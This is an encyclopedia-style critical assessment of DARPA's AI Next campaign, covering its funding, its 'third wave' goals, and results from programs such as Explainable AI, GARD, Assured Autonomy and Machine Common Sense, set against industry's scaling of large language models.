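# Criticism and assessments of DARPA's AI Next campaign

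## The 2018 announcement and the first doubts about it

AI Next was a research campaign of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced it on September 7, 2018, at the close of a symposium for the agency's 60th anniversary. The campaign combined new and existing programs worth about $2 billion over five years. Its purpose was to move artificial intelligence (AI) beyond hand-written rules and statistical learning from data, to a "third wave" of systems that adapt to context and can explain their answers. DARPA now lists the campaign as complete. People disagreed about it from the launch, mostly over how much of it was new and whether the military would ever use the results.

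### DARPA and the three waves

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) attributes this to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik and a need to fund promising ideas that take a long time to develop. DARPA pays teams at universities and companies to do the research, which it organizes into programs that each last a few years under a program manager.

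Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described how the agency works in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ideas come mostly from program managers, who serve limited terms, so people and subjects turn over. Some programs aim to start a research community around a problem the military cares about, while others aim to give soldiers a new capability as fast as possible. Most DARPA work is early-stage research, so its military value depends on a later "transition", the handover of a result to a military user, a company or the public. Turek said that the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient way to get a technology into the Department of Defense.

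DARPA's "three waves" description of AI predates the campaign. John Launchbury, a former DARPA official, says in Galois' *John Launchbury* that he began speaking of the waves in 2015, partly to put his office's research portfolio in context. Arati Prabhakar, an earlier DARPA director, used the same scheme in her slide talk *Powerful But Limited*.

First-wave systems run on rules that experts write by hand. DARPA's usual example is tax software. John Everett, then deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, said in the National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon's Next-Generation Technology* that such systems become brittle and handle surprises badly. Second-wave systems, such as face recognition, learn statistical patterns from large sets of examples. Third-wave systems would adapt to new situations without retraining and explain their decisions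 to users. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of military AI by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the same division. GAO's example of the third wave is an uncrewed ship that can maneuver through weather or contested waters it was not trained for.

DARPA's division of AI history into waves is loose. Its announcement dates the start of the second wave to the 1990s, while GAO dates the field's move into machine learning to around the 1950s. According to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, dated the underlying theory to the 1970s and added that the second wave was unfinished.

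The scheme is more useful as a list of complaints. In announcing AI Next, DARPA (2018) named four faults of second-wave systems:

- They depend on large amounts of high-quality training data.
- They do not adapt to changing conditions.
- They offer few guarantees about how well they will perform.
- They cannot explain their results to users.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, Walker gave reporters the example of a soldier who asks a target-identification system to justify its choice and can get only a confidence estimate, typically a percentage. Walker also objected to the training such systems needed, not only because of its cost but because it had to cover every eventuality, which Walker called "ultimately impossible".

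### What the campaign set out to do

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reports that Walker gave AI Next three tasks: center DARPA's AI work on contextual reasoning, apply existing AI to current security problems, and study the inner workings of present-day systems so that DARPA could guarantee their performance. Much of the campaign was therefore about repairing and using second-wave AI, and judging it only by whether the third wave arrived would leave out that work.

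DARPA's page for the effort, *AI Next Campaign*, divides the work into five areas. "New capabilities" meant applying AI to military problems and the Defense Department's paperwork. "Robust AI" was research into how AI systems fail, which DARPA admitted was poorly understood. "Adversarial AI" dealt with deliberate attacks, such as small changes to an input that would fool a machine but never a person. "High performance AI" covered faster chips that use less power and methods that need less labeled data. "Next generation AI" covered explanation and common sense.

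Nearly all of the campaign's goals are open-ended. For example, there is no numerical threshold for when a system has acquired common sense. The exceptions are two targets in the original announcement, which were to vet a security clearance in a week and to accredit a software system for operational use in a day. Even these were described only as things that the areas to be explored "may include". DARPA's later campaign page mentions both processes but omits the time limits.

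The campaign also included AI Exploration, a program of small, fast awards that DARPA had launched seven weeks earlier with *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018). Under the rules in its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), DARPA would publish a topic and aim to have researchers at work within 90 days. A team would spend three to nine months on a feasibility study and, if DARPA chose to continue, another nine to fifteen on a proof of concept. The whole project could take no more than about 18 months and cost no more than $1 million, including any money the researchers contributed. DARPA did not plan to buy anything at the end, but it kept the option of paying for further work on a promising prototype.

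DARPA described these awards as a key component of AI Next, but they were a small part of its funding. Agency officials told GAO that they had awarded 26 projects by May 2021. If each project received a single award within the original limit, the total was at most $26 million, a little over 1 percent of the campaign's funding.

### Doubts at the launch

Some observers took the $2 billion as a turning point. Gregory Allen, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "a massive deal" in Drew Harwell's *Washington Post* report *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research* (2018). He saw it as the first sign that the United States was giving advanced AI the funding and seriousness it needed, and compared it with China's spending. He later worked at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which used DARPA's research.

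In *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence's 'Valley of Death'?*, Chris Cornillie was less enthusiastic and saw mostly continuity in the announcement. Some commentators read it as a rebuke to Google, which had just pulled out of a Pentagon drone-imagery contract. Cornillie was a market analyst at Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, and wrote for readers looking for federal contracts, who had a practical interest in how much of the money was new.

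Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year. DARPA already expected to spend $448 million on AI in fiscal 2019, up from $307 million in fiscal 2017. Five years of spending at the 2019 level would total $2.24 billion, which fits DARPA's phrase "more than $2 billion." Cornillie cautiously concluded that "it's not clear how much new spending there will be."

At the launch, Walker described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would comprise all of DARPA's AI investments, so the $2 billion did not come on top of other AI work the agency was funding. The $400 million and the $448 million therefore measure the same thing, at least roughly. The increase of almost half between 2017 and 2019 was real on Cornillie's figures, but DARPA had planned most of it before it named the campaign.

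Cornillie's second doubt was about what happens after the research. The Pentagon had paid technology companies for dozens of prototypes and put few, if any, into production. Of the companies that had worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for buying commercial technology, only two had received large awards to move from prototype to production. One of those awards fell from $950 million to $65 million within a month, and the department revoked it after GAO upheld a competitor's protest. Amir Husain, the chief executive of an AI startup, told Cornillie that the link between such projects and large-scale deployment "is broken". His company had earned about $795,000 from an Air Force prototype, so he was well placed to judge, but it also stood to gain from easier procurement.

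This criticism was about Pentagon buying in general, but it applies to AI Next because a DARPA spokesperson confirmed to Cornillie that most of the $2 billion would stay in basic and applied research, well short of the gap. In November 2015, as Inside Defense reported, GAO found that DARPA itself had made limited use of the Defense Department's programs for moving technology to users, and that neither DARPA nor the department had defined policies for managing those handovers.

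Cornillie still called AI Next "a step in the right direction" if the goal was long-run technological competitiveness. This is consistent with both doubts, since steady funding for early research can be worthwhile even when little of it is new and another part of the department handles the next stage badly.

Ron Brachman, who managed DARPA's AI programs for three years until 2005, raised a different difficulty, that the goal was still very far away. At the same symposium, before Walker's announcement, he said that building a system with the competence of a three-year-old would probably take "some gigantic Manhattan Project". The field had expert systems, fairly robust robots and image recognition, but had not managed to combine them with one another and with common sense.

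Brachman's remark was about the whole field, and he did not oppose DARPA. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) credited the agency's projects with "quantum leaps" in machine intelligence. The Center for Public Integrity noted that the Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or about $28 billion in 2018. By that measure, AI Next's budget was about a fourteenth of what Brachman had in mind, and it had to cover many other things besides common sense. In the same article, the Center described DARPA officials as "opaque" about how the research would get computers to explain key decisions to people during a battle.

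### Why the campaign is hard to grade

No one seems to have settled which programs belonged to AI Next. AFP's *US military investing $2 bn in 'next generation' artificial intelligence* (2018) reports around 20 existing projects, with new ones to follow. The Center for Public Integrity, citing the agency, puts the number at about 25. A later DARPA timeline refers to "some 50 new and existing programs". Walker said at the launch that 80 of DARPA's 250 programs involved AI.

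In the announcement, DARPA counted more than 20 programs trying to advance AI and more than 60 that only applied it, which together account for Walker's figure of 80. The figure of 50 matches neither group, though programs that began after 2018 may account for part of it. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2019 that DARPA had launched nine major research projects through AI Next.

Several programs were also well under way before the campaign began. The explainable AI program started in 2017. The campaign page lists detecting fraudulent imagery as existing work, and DARPA's Media Forensics program on that subject started in 2016. DARPA can take credit when such programs succeed, but it is hard to attribute their success to a decision that Walker announced in September 2018.

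DARPA's spending on AI is also hard to determine. For fiscal 2020, Inside Defense reported the Defense Department's figure for DARPA's AI research. Chris Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, searched that year's budget documents for five terms, including "machine learning" and "neural network", and arrived at a total almost $100 million higher. The White House published a figure for the following year.

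| Fiscal year | DARPA spending on AI research, planned or requested | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $307 million | Cornillie |
| 2019 | $448 million | Cornillie |
| 2020 | $409 million | Inside Defense, from the Defense Department |
| 2020 | $506 million | Cornillie, by keyword search |
| 2021 | $459 million | White House |

DARPA's AI budget stayed a little above $400 million a year by the official figures, which supports the view that the campaign continued earlier work, but it was still rising by the keyword count. Cornillie distrusted that rise. Across the Pentagon, more than 70 of the 254 research activities that continued from 2019 had no recognizable AI in the earlier budget but mentioned it in their descriptions by 2020. Cornillie said this might be "AI-washing", the relabeling of ordinary projects to attract money, but allowed that some of the additions could be genuine.

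DARPA's budget document *Information & Communications Technology* has a line for "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis", which went from $69 million in fiscal 2018 to $97 million in 2019 and a requested $161 million in 2020. This large increase for research on AI itself is evidence against the view that AI Next was only a new label. Yet the planned amounts on this line for 2020 to 2024 add up to about $869 million, so more than half of the campaign's $2 billion would have had to come from AI work elsewhere in the budget, where it is much harder to trace. GAO had the same problem across the department. Officials could not supply the funding for the 685 AI projects in their first inventory, because AI is usually one part of a program and the budget does not list the cost of that part separately.

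Everett told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that DARPA was taking on challenges that "might not come to fruition for a decade", so a fair assessment of some of the work may have to wait until near the end of the 2020s. By then, AI programs may no longer be a meaningful category at DARPA, since Turek estimated in 2024 that about 70 percent of the agency's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form.

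An official evaluation could have resolved many of these doubts, but searches found none by GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general, the Congressional Research Service or the National Academies that covers the campaign as a whole. The inspector general's reports cover related subjects. *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) concerns rules and data security across the department, and a 2024 evaluation concerns the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is separate from DARPA.

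GAO's February 2022 review comes closest to an assessment of AI Next, but it covered AI for weapon systems across the military and did not assess the campaign itself. GAO interviewed DARPA officials for the review. It classed contextual adaptation as a "potential future" type of AI and cited a 2021 Stanford University panel whose experts agreed that the field had not reached it. That finding concerned AI in general and came three years into the five-year campaign. DARPA now marks the program as complete on its AI Next page but does not state there which aims it met.

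## What the programs delivered, 2017 to 2024

There is no official assessment of the whole campaign, so the best evidence comes from individual programs. Four of them addressed faults that DARPA had found in second-wave AI. The Explainable AI program (XAI) worked on explanations, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) on defending against deliberate attacks, Assured Autonomy on safety guarantees, and Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) on adapting to new conditions. They are a small sample of about 50 programs, and XAI is by far the best documented.

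XAI, L2M, Assured Autonomy and GARD all fall within AI Next if the campaign covered all of DARPA's AI investments, as Walker said at the launch. A month later, *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018) showed the first three in the agency's AI portfolio and listed adversarial AI among the subjects for new programs. DARPA announced GARD the following February. Only GARD could have resulted from the campaign, since the other three were already running.

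### How DARPA tested explanations

DARPA began planning XAI in 2015, and the research started in May 2017. David Gunning created the program and managed it until 2019. It was intended for people who rely on AI systems they didn't build, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system flagged certain activity. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that meeting that need would require more explainable models, better ways of presenting explanations, and an understanding of the psychology involved.

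*DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective published as the work ended, gives the fullest account. DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and one to study the psychology of explanation, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. Broadly, the builders could use models whose structure people can follow, modify a deep neural network to produce explanations along with its predictions, or experiment on a finished model from outside and infer a simpler approximation of it.

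DARPA assumed at the start that there was a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models but the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, were the easiest to explain but the least accurate. The agency wanted a range of methods so that designers could choose the right balance for each use.

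About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, about 85 percent, worked unsupervised, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The total is therefore weaker evidence about trained operators working under pressure than its size suggests.

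Matt Turek, who took over the program in 2019, summarized its findings in a 2021 slide talk, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough. He said explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. He gave no figures for the size of these effects.

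The findings only partly support Walker's example of a soldier questioning a target-identification system. Explanations help most when the task is hard and the system may be wrong, as in the soldier's case, but the soldier may have little attention to spare for reading them.

Some individual results were encouraging. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system for diagnosing collapsed lungs that explained each decision by showing the user selected examples from what it had learned. Radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that people trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could also give it advice than when it only explained its decisions.

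### Guided Zoom

One XAI method, Guided Zoom, uses explanations to correct an image classifier's mistakes. The classifier first produces its leading guesses, such as two similar types of aircraft, and an explanation algorithm finds the part of the image that supports each guess. Guided Zoom compares that evidence with what the classifier relied on for the same type during training, and revises the answer if another guess has better support. It is most useful for categories that differ only in small details.

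Turek reported these results for a standard image-recognition network. The last column follows from the other two.

| Images | Accuracy without Guided Zoom | Accuracy with Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These gains are modest, but they count against DARPA's starting assumption because a technique built for explanation made the classifier more accurate. Gunning and colleagues drew the same lesson from the program but added that it may not hold in every case. However, the accuracy figures do not measure whether people understood the classifier better, which was the purpose of XAI.

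### What the managers conceded

DARPA asked the psychology team to summarize theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and check the model against the other teams' results. The team completed the summary, and its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a bibliography of about 60 pages. The retrospective calls the computational model "a bridge too far", and the team instead produced descriptive models of how people come to understand a system.

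DARPA had planned to evaluate all the systems on common problems in data analysis and autonomy, but dropped this plan to let the teams explore many subjects. The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user study, including the choice of task, participants and analysis. The scoring probably improved the studies, but a well-designed study can still show that an explanation is useless. Without common problems, DARPA had no direct way to rank the eleven teams' methods.

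Gunning and colleagues also concluded that there was no universal solution, since a doctor, a patient and a medical review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. They said researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

All four authors had a stake in the program. Gunning and Turek had managed it, Eric Vorm had led the evaluation team, and Yunyan Wang had given DARPA technical support as a contractor. Peer review was also quick. The journal received the paper on November 9, 2021, had its reviews by November 15, and accepted a revised version on November 30. The paper's admissions of failure are therefore more persuasive than its conclusion that XAI made "a significant contribution".

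The paper also described the "AI apocalypse" as having faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity". The XAI program did not test this claim. Its user studies measured how people work with particular systems, which shows little about the dangers of much more capable ones. A year later, ChatGPT made those dangers a mainstream subject again.

### What the teams and later surveys found

The research teams' own papers give a better sense of the difficulties. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from the research company Charles River Analytics and two universities trained an AI agent to play Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies deliberately, but the researchers could not get sensible explanations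 of its moves.

Researchers eventually suspected that the problem was in the Amidar agent rather than in their explanation method. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing between them, so there was no strategy to explain. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, cites Adamson's view that XAI rested on the assumption that researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained. The Amidar agent is a counterexample to that assumption, although the search for an explanation exposed a serious weakness in the agent.

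The team's final study used a small game built in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants could choose when to use an AI helper, which the researchers had rigged to fail in about a third of the rounds. One hidden rule made it stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing explanations, participants got better at judging when the helper would fail, and their scores improved. Some used their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

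This is good evidence that explanations can help people work with a flawed system, but the conditions were favorable. The planted faults, unlike the Amidar agent's, followed short rules that a person could learn. Participants also had a tutorial, read explanations aloud and studied recordings afterward, without time pressure. Some still rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Others gave up on the helper after a few failures. An earlier, more complex version of the game had worked poorly because the team could not explain so much behavior to a non-expert in about an hour.

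*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University, reports an experiment in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw charts of the rewards it expected, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group did. In every group, success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice.

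The team got better results after it changed how people used the explanations. It adapted the US Army's "after-action review", so that users predicted the agent's move, watched what happened, and then wrote down why. In a later experiment, users who followed this procedure made 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for users who had the same explanations but did not follow it. More of their reports were correct, and they found more of the agent's ten known flaws, which had arisen naturally, unlike those in the StarCraft II study. The difference came from the procedure, and the military could teach such a procedure without any advance in AI.

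Both teams reported disappointing results even though DARPA funded them. Research outside the program had similar findings. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a system better, but objective tests of their understanding gave mixed results, as did studies of trust.

DARPA's stated aim was for users to "appropriately trust" AI, that is, to rely on it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Turek told CSIS in 2024 that people whose first experiences with a system were good tended to trust it too much, while those whose first experiences were bad tended to trust it too little. An explanation that only made people more confident in a system could worsen excessive trust.

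XAI's emphasis on testing was nonetheless unusual. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 20 percent of evaluations in the field involve human subjects, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory has reported that researchers often do not test explainable AI on people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) states that there was still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability, and that many methods failed to give non-experts useful explanations. Paterakis and colleagues were proposing their own framework, so they had some reason to stress these gaps. They were criticizing the whole field, but non-experts were the users DARPA had set out to help.

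### GARD: defending AI against deception

GARD started with a very ambitious goal. Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that machine learning must be made "incapable of being deceived". Someone who knows how an image-recognition system works can design a sticker that makes the system overlook a tank or mistake it for a school bus. Existing defenses worked against the attacks their designers had in mind but often failed against others. DARPA wanted defenses against broad classes of attack, a theory of why systems are vulnerable, and a realistic way to test them.

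The best-documented results are the testing tools, which DARPA's *GARD* lists as free for other researchers to use. Armory is a virtual testbed that runs repeatable attacks against a proposed defense. APRICOT is a set of images for studying physical stickers and patches that fool object detectors. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is a software library of attacks and defenses. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that ART originated outside GARD and that GARD researchers worked to develop it further, so the program deserves only part of the credit for it.

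Turek said in 2024 that GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses". This may well be true, but a defense can be the best available and still fail. There is no sign that GARD made any system impossible to deceive.

GARD has the clearest transition of the four programs. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a 2025 conference presentation, IBM worked with a program in the Chief Digital and AI Office to build a version of ART for military uses such as drones and surveillance.

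### Assured Autonomy: safety guarantees for learned controllers

Engineers can often prove that conventional control software will stay within safe limits. This is much harder for a neural network, whose behavior comes from its training data. To address this, Assured Autonomy combined mathematical analysis of the network before use with a monitor that checks the system during operation and intervenes when it detects signs of a problem.

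DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a test of this approach on a small Boeing test aircraft as it taxied. When the monitor detected an obstacle, the aircraft steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. The Assured Autonomy program's website describes a related demonstration in which researchers simulated a defect in the learned component and the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. Other teams tested their methods on a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

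The monitor removes the need to prove the network correct in every situation. The guarantee depends instead on the monitor detecting a problem in time and on a safe response being available. For example, an aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway, but it needs a different response in flight.

Turek told CSIS that DARPA's researchers went on to build a learned system for avoiding other aircraft and tested it in a real aircraft. This is probably the system described in a paper by Cofer and colleagues, cited in *RTAEval* (2023), on the flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with a run-time safety system. Turek claimed only that DARPA could make "assured statements around certain classes of machine learning algorithms".

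The program manager, Sandeep Neema, said in 2020 that the technology still needed important work before real-world deployment. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records that the program released its toolbox to researchers and planned to release it through the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Searches found no confirmation that the release through the center took place, or that the military was using the toolbox in 2025 or 2026.

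### Lifelong Learning Machines

Of the four programs, L2M came closest to DARPA's idea of a third wave. The others mostly tried to make second-wave systems safer or easier to understand. In a 2020 slide, Scherlis, then director of the Information Innovation Office, put XAI's techniques under the heading "Explain second wave AI".

L2M was meant to solve "catastrophic forgetting". A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its internal connections. Training it on a new task changes those strengths, which can wipe out its ability to do the old one. Developers usually avoid this by training the network in advance and then leaving it fixed. Siegelmann, who managed both L2M and GARD, said in Fox News' *Pentagon approaches massive new AI, machine learning breakthrough* that a fixed system may fail if it encounters something different enough. L2M's researchers studied the mechanisms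 that let animals keep learning and tried to turn them into algorithms.

Of the four programs, the one most directly about adaptation has the weakest public record, and there is little official evidence of what it achieved. Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, gave the Senate one result, that researchers had solved problems in building and training a neural network that could reproduce itself. This early finding does not show that a machine could learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Searches found no retrospective by the program's managers and no transition to a military user.

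### Research, community and use

These programs can be judged by whether they produced published research, a lasting research community, or a capability that soldiers use. Turek described the last two as aims. Published research is the easiest standard to meet, and XAI's user studies, including the discouraging ones, clearly meet it. Programs pursue different aims, so it would be unfair to judge them all by whether their results reached the field.

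DARPA's claim to have built a community is plausible but easy to overstate. Its XAI program seems to have enlarged a field that was already forming. Turek told CSIS that the term "explainable AI" was not really established when XAI began, and that the program "helped advance the research community". But Gunning and colleagues name LIME, a method for approximating an opaque model with a simpler one, among the ideas already emerging in 2015, and Rong and colleagues identified it as one of the foundational methods in the user studies they reviewed. Assured Autonomy has a more concrete claim, since its briefing credits it with safety workshops and a competition for tools that verify neural networks.

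Evidence that the military used the programs' results is much weaker. XAI's managers collected its code and papers in a public toolkit, but that does not show that anyone in the military adopted them. GARD came closest, with software that a Pentagon office could use to test other AI systems. Searches found no military unit relying on results from any of the four programs in operations by 2026, although the military might not disclose such use. DARPA has continued to fund work on the same problems. Its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists "explanation and assurance" among the techniques the agency is funding, and presents the agency's next initiative, AI Forward, as "Building on the success of AI Next".

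## Whether industry's large models overtook the campaign, 2020 to 2026

While DARPA's programs were running, AI companies developed large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. These models could do some of what DARPA had wanted from third-wave AI, and companies built them largely by making second-wave AI much bigger. This suggests a harsher criticism of AI Next than any made at its launch, which is that industry overtook the campaign by a route DARPA had thought inadequate.

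### The argument from scaling

The argument has three steps:

1. DARPA bet that statistical learning would need new theory to overcome its faults.
2. Companies kept statistical learning and scaled it up.
3. The resulting models gained abilities that DARPA had assigned to the third wave.

DARPA roughly bet that AI would need new approaches to overcome the limits of its second wave, statistical machine learning. In 2018 DARPA said it was seeking "new theories and applications" that could let machines adapt to changing situations, and Prabhakar had described the second wave as "amazingly effective" but with fundamental limitations. DARPA still worked on neural networks in its L2M and GARD programs.

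The companies' approach rested on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that models will keep becoming more capable as their size, training data and computing power increase. Turek explained the reasoning to CSIS. Researchers have found that models predict the next word, or part of a word, more accurately as the models and their training data grow, following regular trends known as scaling laws. The hypothesis goes further, holding that a model can only keep improving its predictions by building an internal model of the world, and that this makes it more intelligent. For example, a model that reliably predicts the next line of a physics solution may have had to learn some physics.

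GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was the first dramatic test of scale. It was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern noted that greater size had continued to bring benefits, which surprised most people, including Gwern. GPT-3 could also attempt a new task from an instruction or a few examples, without retraining, which resembles the adaptation DARPA wanted. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled an early consensus among researchers that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing because such a large increase in size had produced only moderate gains on benchmarks. Two years on, Gwern judged that the scaling hypothesis had held up.

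Gwern was writing about AI in general, so applying this history to AI Next is an inference. Searches found no named analyst who makes the whole argument against the campaign, though some people dispute parts of it.

One of them, Turek, put ChatGPT in the second wave in a March 2023 interview with DefenseScoop, *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*, and said he had not yet seen a successful example of third-wave AI. The disagreement is partly about definitions. DARPA's 2018 announcement defined third-wave AI by its ability to adapt to context, while Turek described it by its method, combining rules with statistics. Under Turek's definition, a purely statistical language model could never belong to the third wave, however well it adapted. That definition lets DARPA keep ChatGPT in the second wave, but it does not show that the agency backed the better method.

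Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at the defense research firm Forecast International, makes a fuller case for DARPA in the firm's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). He argues that the third wave has yet to arrive and that DARPA is doing work that companies neglect. His main example is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a DARPA program on hybrid systems, which combine a learned statistical model with explicit rules, logic or proof. ANSR's budget for fiscal 2023 to 2026 was about $47 million. Carchidi says the program would be unnecessary if companies had already secured the future of AI as a partner in defense. But the program's existence shows only that DARPA thinks the problem is unsolved.

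Carchidi's historical argument in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning* is better. He recalls DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, which aimed to build a general-purpose expert system when expert systems were the most promising kind of AI. The initiative produced useful work on vision and speech but never the general system, and it was over by 1993. After that experience, DARPA had good reason not to assume that the leading technique of 2018 would keep improving, although it did.

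### Machine Common Sense

The Machine Common Sense program is a good test of the argument because DARPA described in advance how it might measure success. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) identifies the program as part of AI Next. In October 2018, David Gunning, who had also created XAI, defined its goal in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* as the background knowledge that lets people answer questions such as whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. He proposed two strategies.

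One was to build a system that learns from experience, as a baby does. It would develop a basic understanding of objects, agents with goals, and places, and researchers would compare it with children up to 18 months old. The other was to build a system that learns by reading the web, "like a research librarian". It would answer questions about everyday life as well as an average adult does, and researchers would test it on benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle.

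MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) gave a sample question about whether a plant near a window will produce more oxygen, carbon dioxide or water than an identical plant in a dark room. The magazine commented that giving a machine many earlier questions would not solve the problem reliably.

Language models soon did well on the text questions. On October 11, 2018, the day DARPA announced the program, Google researchers posted *BERT*, a paper on a new language model. BERT scored 86.3 percent on SWAG, one of the Allen Institute's tests of commonsense inference, slightly above a human expert's 85 percent. The test's designers then made a harder version. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues reported that people scored over 95 percent on it and the best models less than 48 percent. In March 2023, when the program had about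 a year left, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave GPT-4's score on the harder version as 95.3 percent.

There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. BERT's sharp drop on the harder version suggests that it had passed the original partly by using patterns in the answers. The training data of models trained on the web may also have included some test questions. The Allen Institute's benchmarks also included questions about images, which these results do not cover. Still, DARPA had chosen this kind of test as its measure, and a commercial model matched people on a hard version of it without the special commonsense system that Gunning had proposed.

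Even some of the successful hybrid work depended on industry. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, describe how researchers extracted commonsense knowledge from GPT-3, stored it in a structured form, and used it to build a much smaller model. The small model was better than GPT-3 at commonsense reasoning, but the method required GPT-3.

*Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes how DARPA's evaluators tested the infant strategy. Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, so the evaluators showed AI systems short videos and asked for an equivalent signal of surprise. In one test, an object passed behind two screens, and in the impossible version it didn't appear in the gap between them. The evaluators varied the object's path and whether the system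 had seen such an object in training, so they could tell what caused an error. Developers could generate practice scenes only of possible events.

All the systems were more likely to call a possible scene impossible than to call an impossible scene possible. They also did better, on average, when objects moved in a straight line than when someone tossed them. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) presented another test from the program's evaluators in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* and found that recent deep-learning models did not reason about other agents as infants do. Researchers at IBM, MIT and Harvard, also working in the program, released a similar test of reasoning about agents. According to IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021), their results suggested that a model would need knowledge of objects and plans, either built in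 or acquired, to reach human level on such tests.

Searches found no record of a language model passing the program's infant tests. The closest recent evidence is *BabyVision*, a January 2026 benchmark of visual abilities that people develop before language. Leading models struggled with its tests of basic perception, even though Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8 percent on a set of college-level questions with images. *BabyVision* compares models with children aged 3 to 12, so it is not the same as DARPA's tests, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. On the available evidence, industry overtook the program on written common sense, but it is unclear whether its models also did so on the common sense babies have.

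### How DARPA changed its plans

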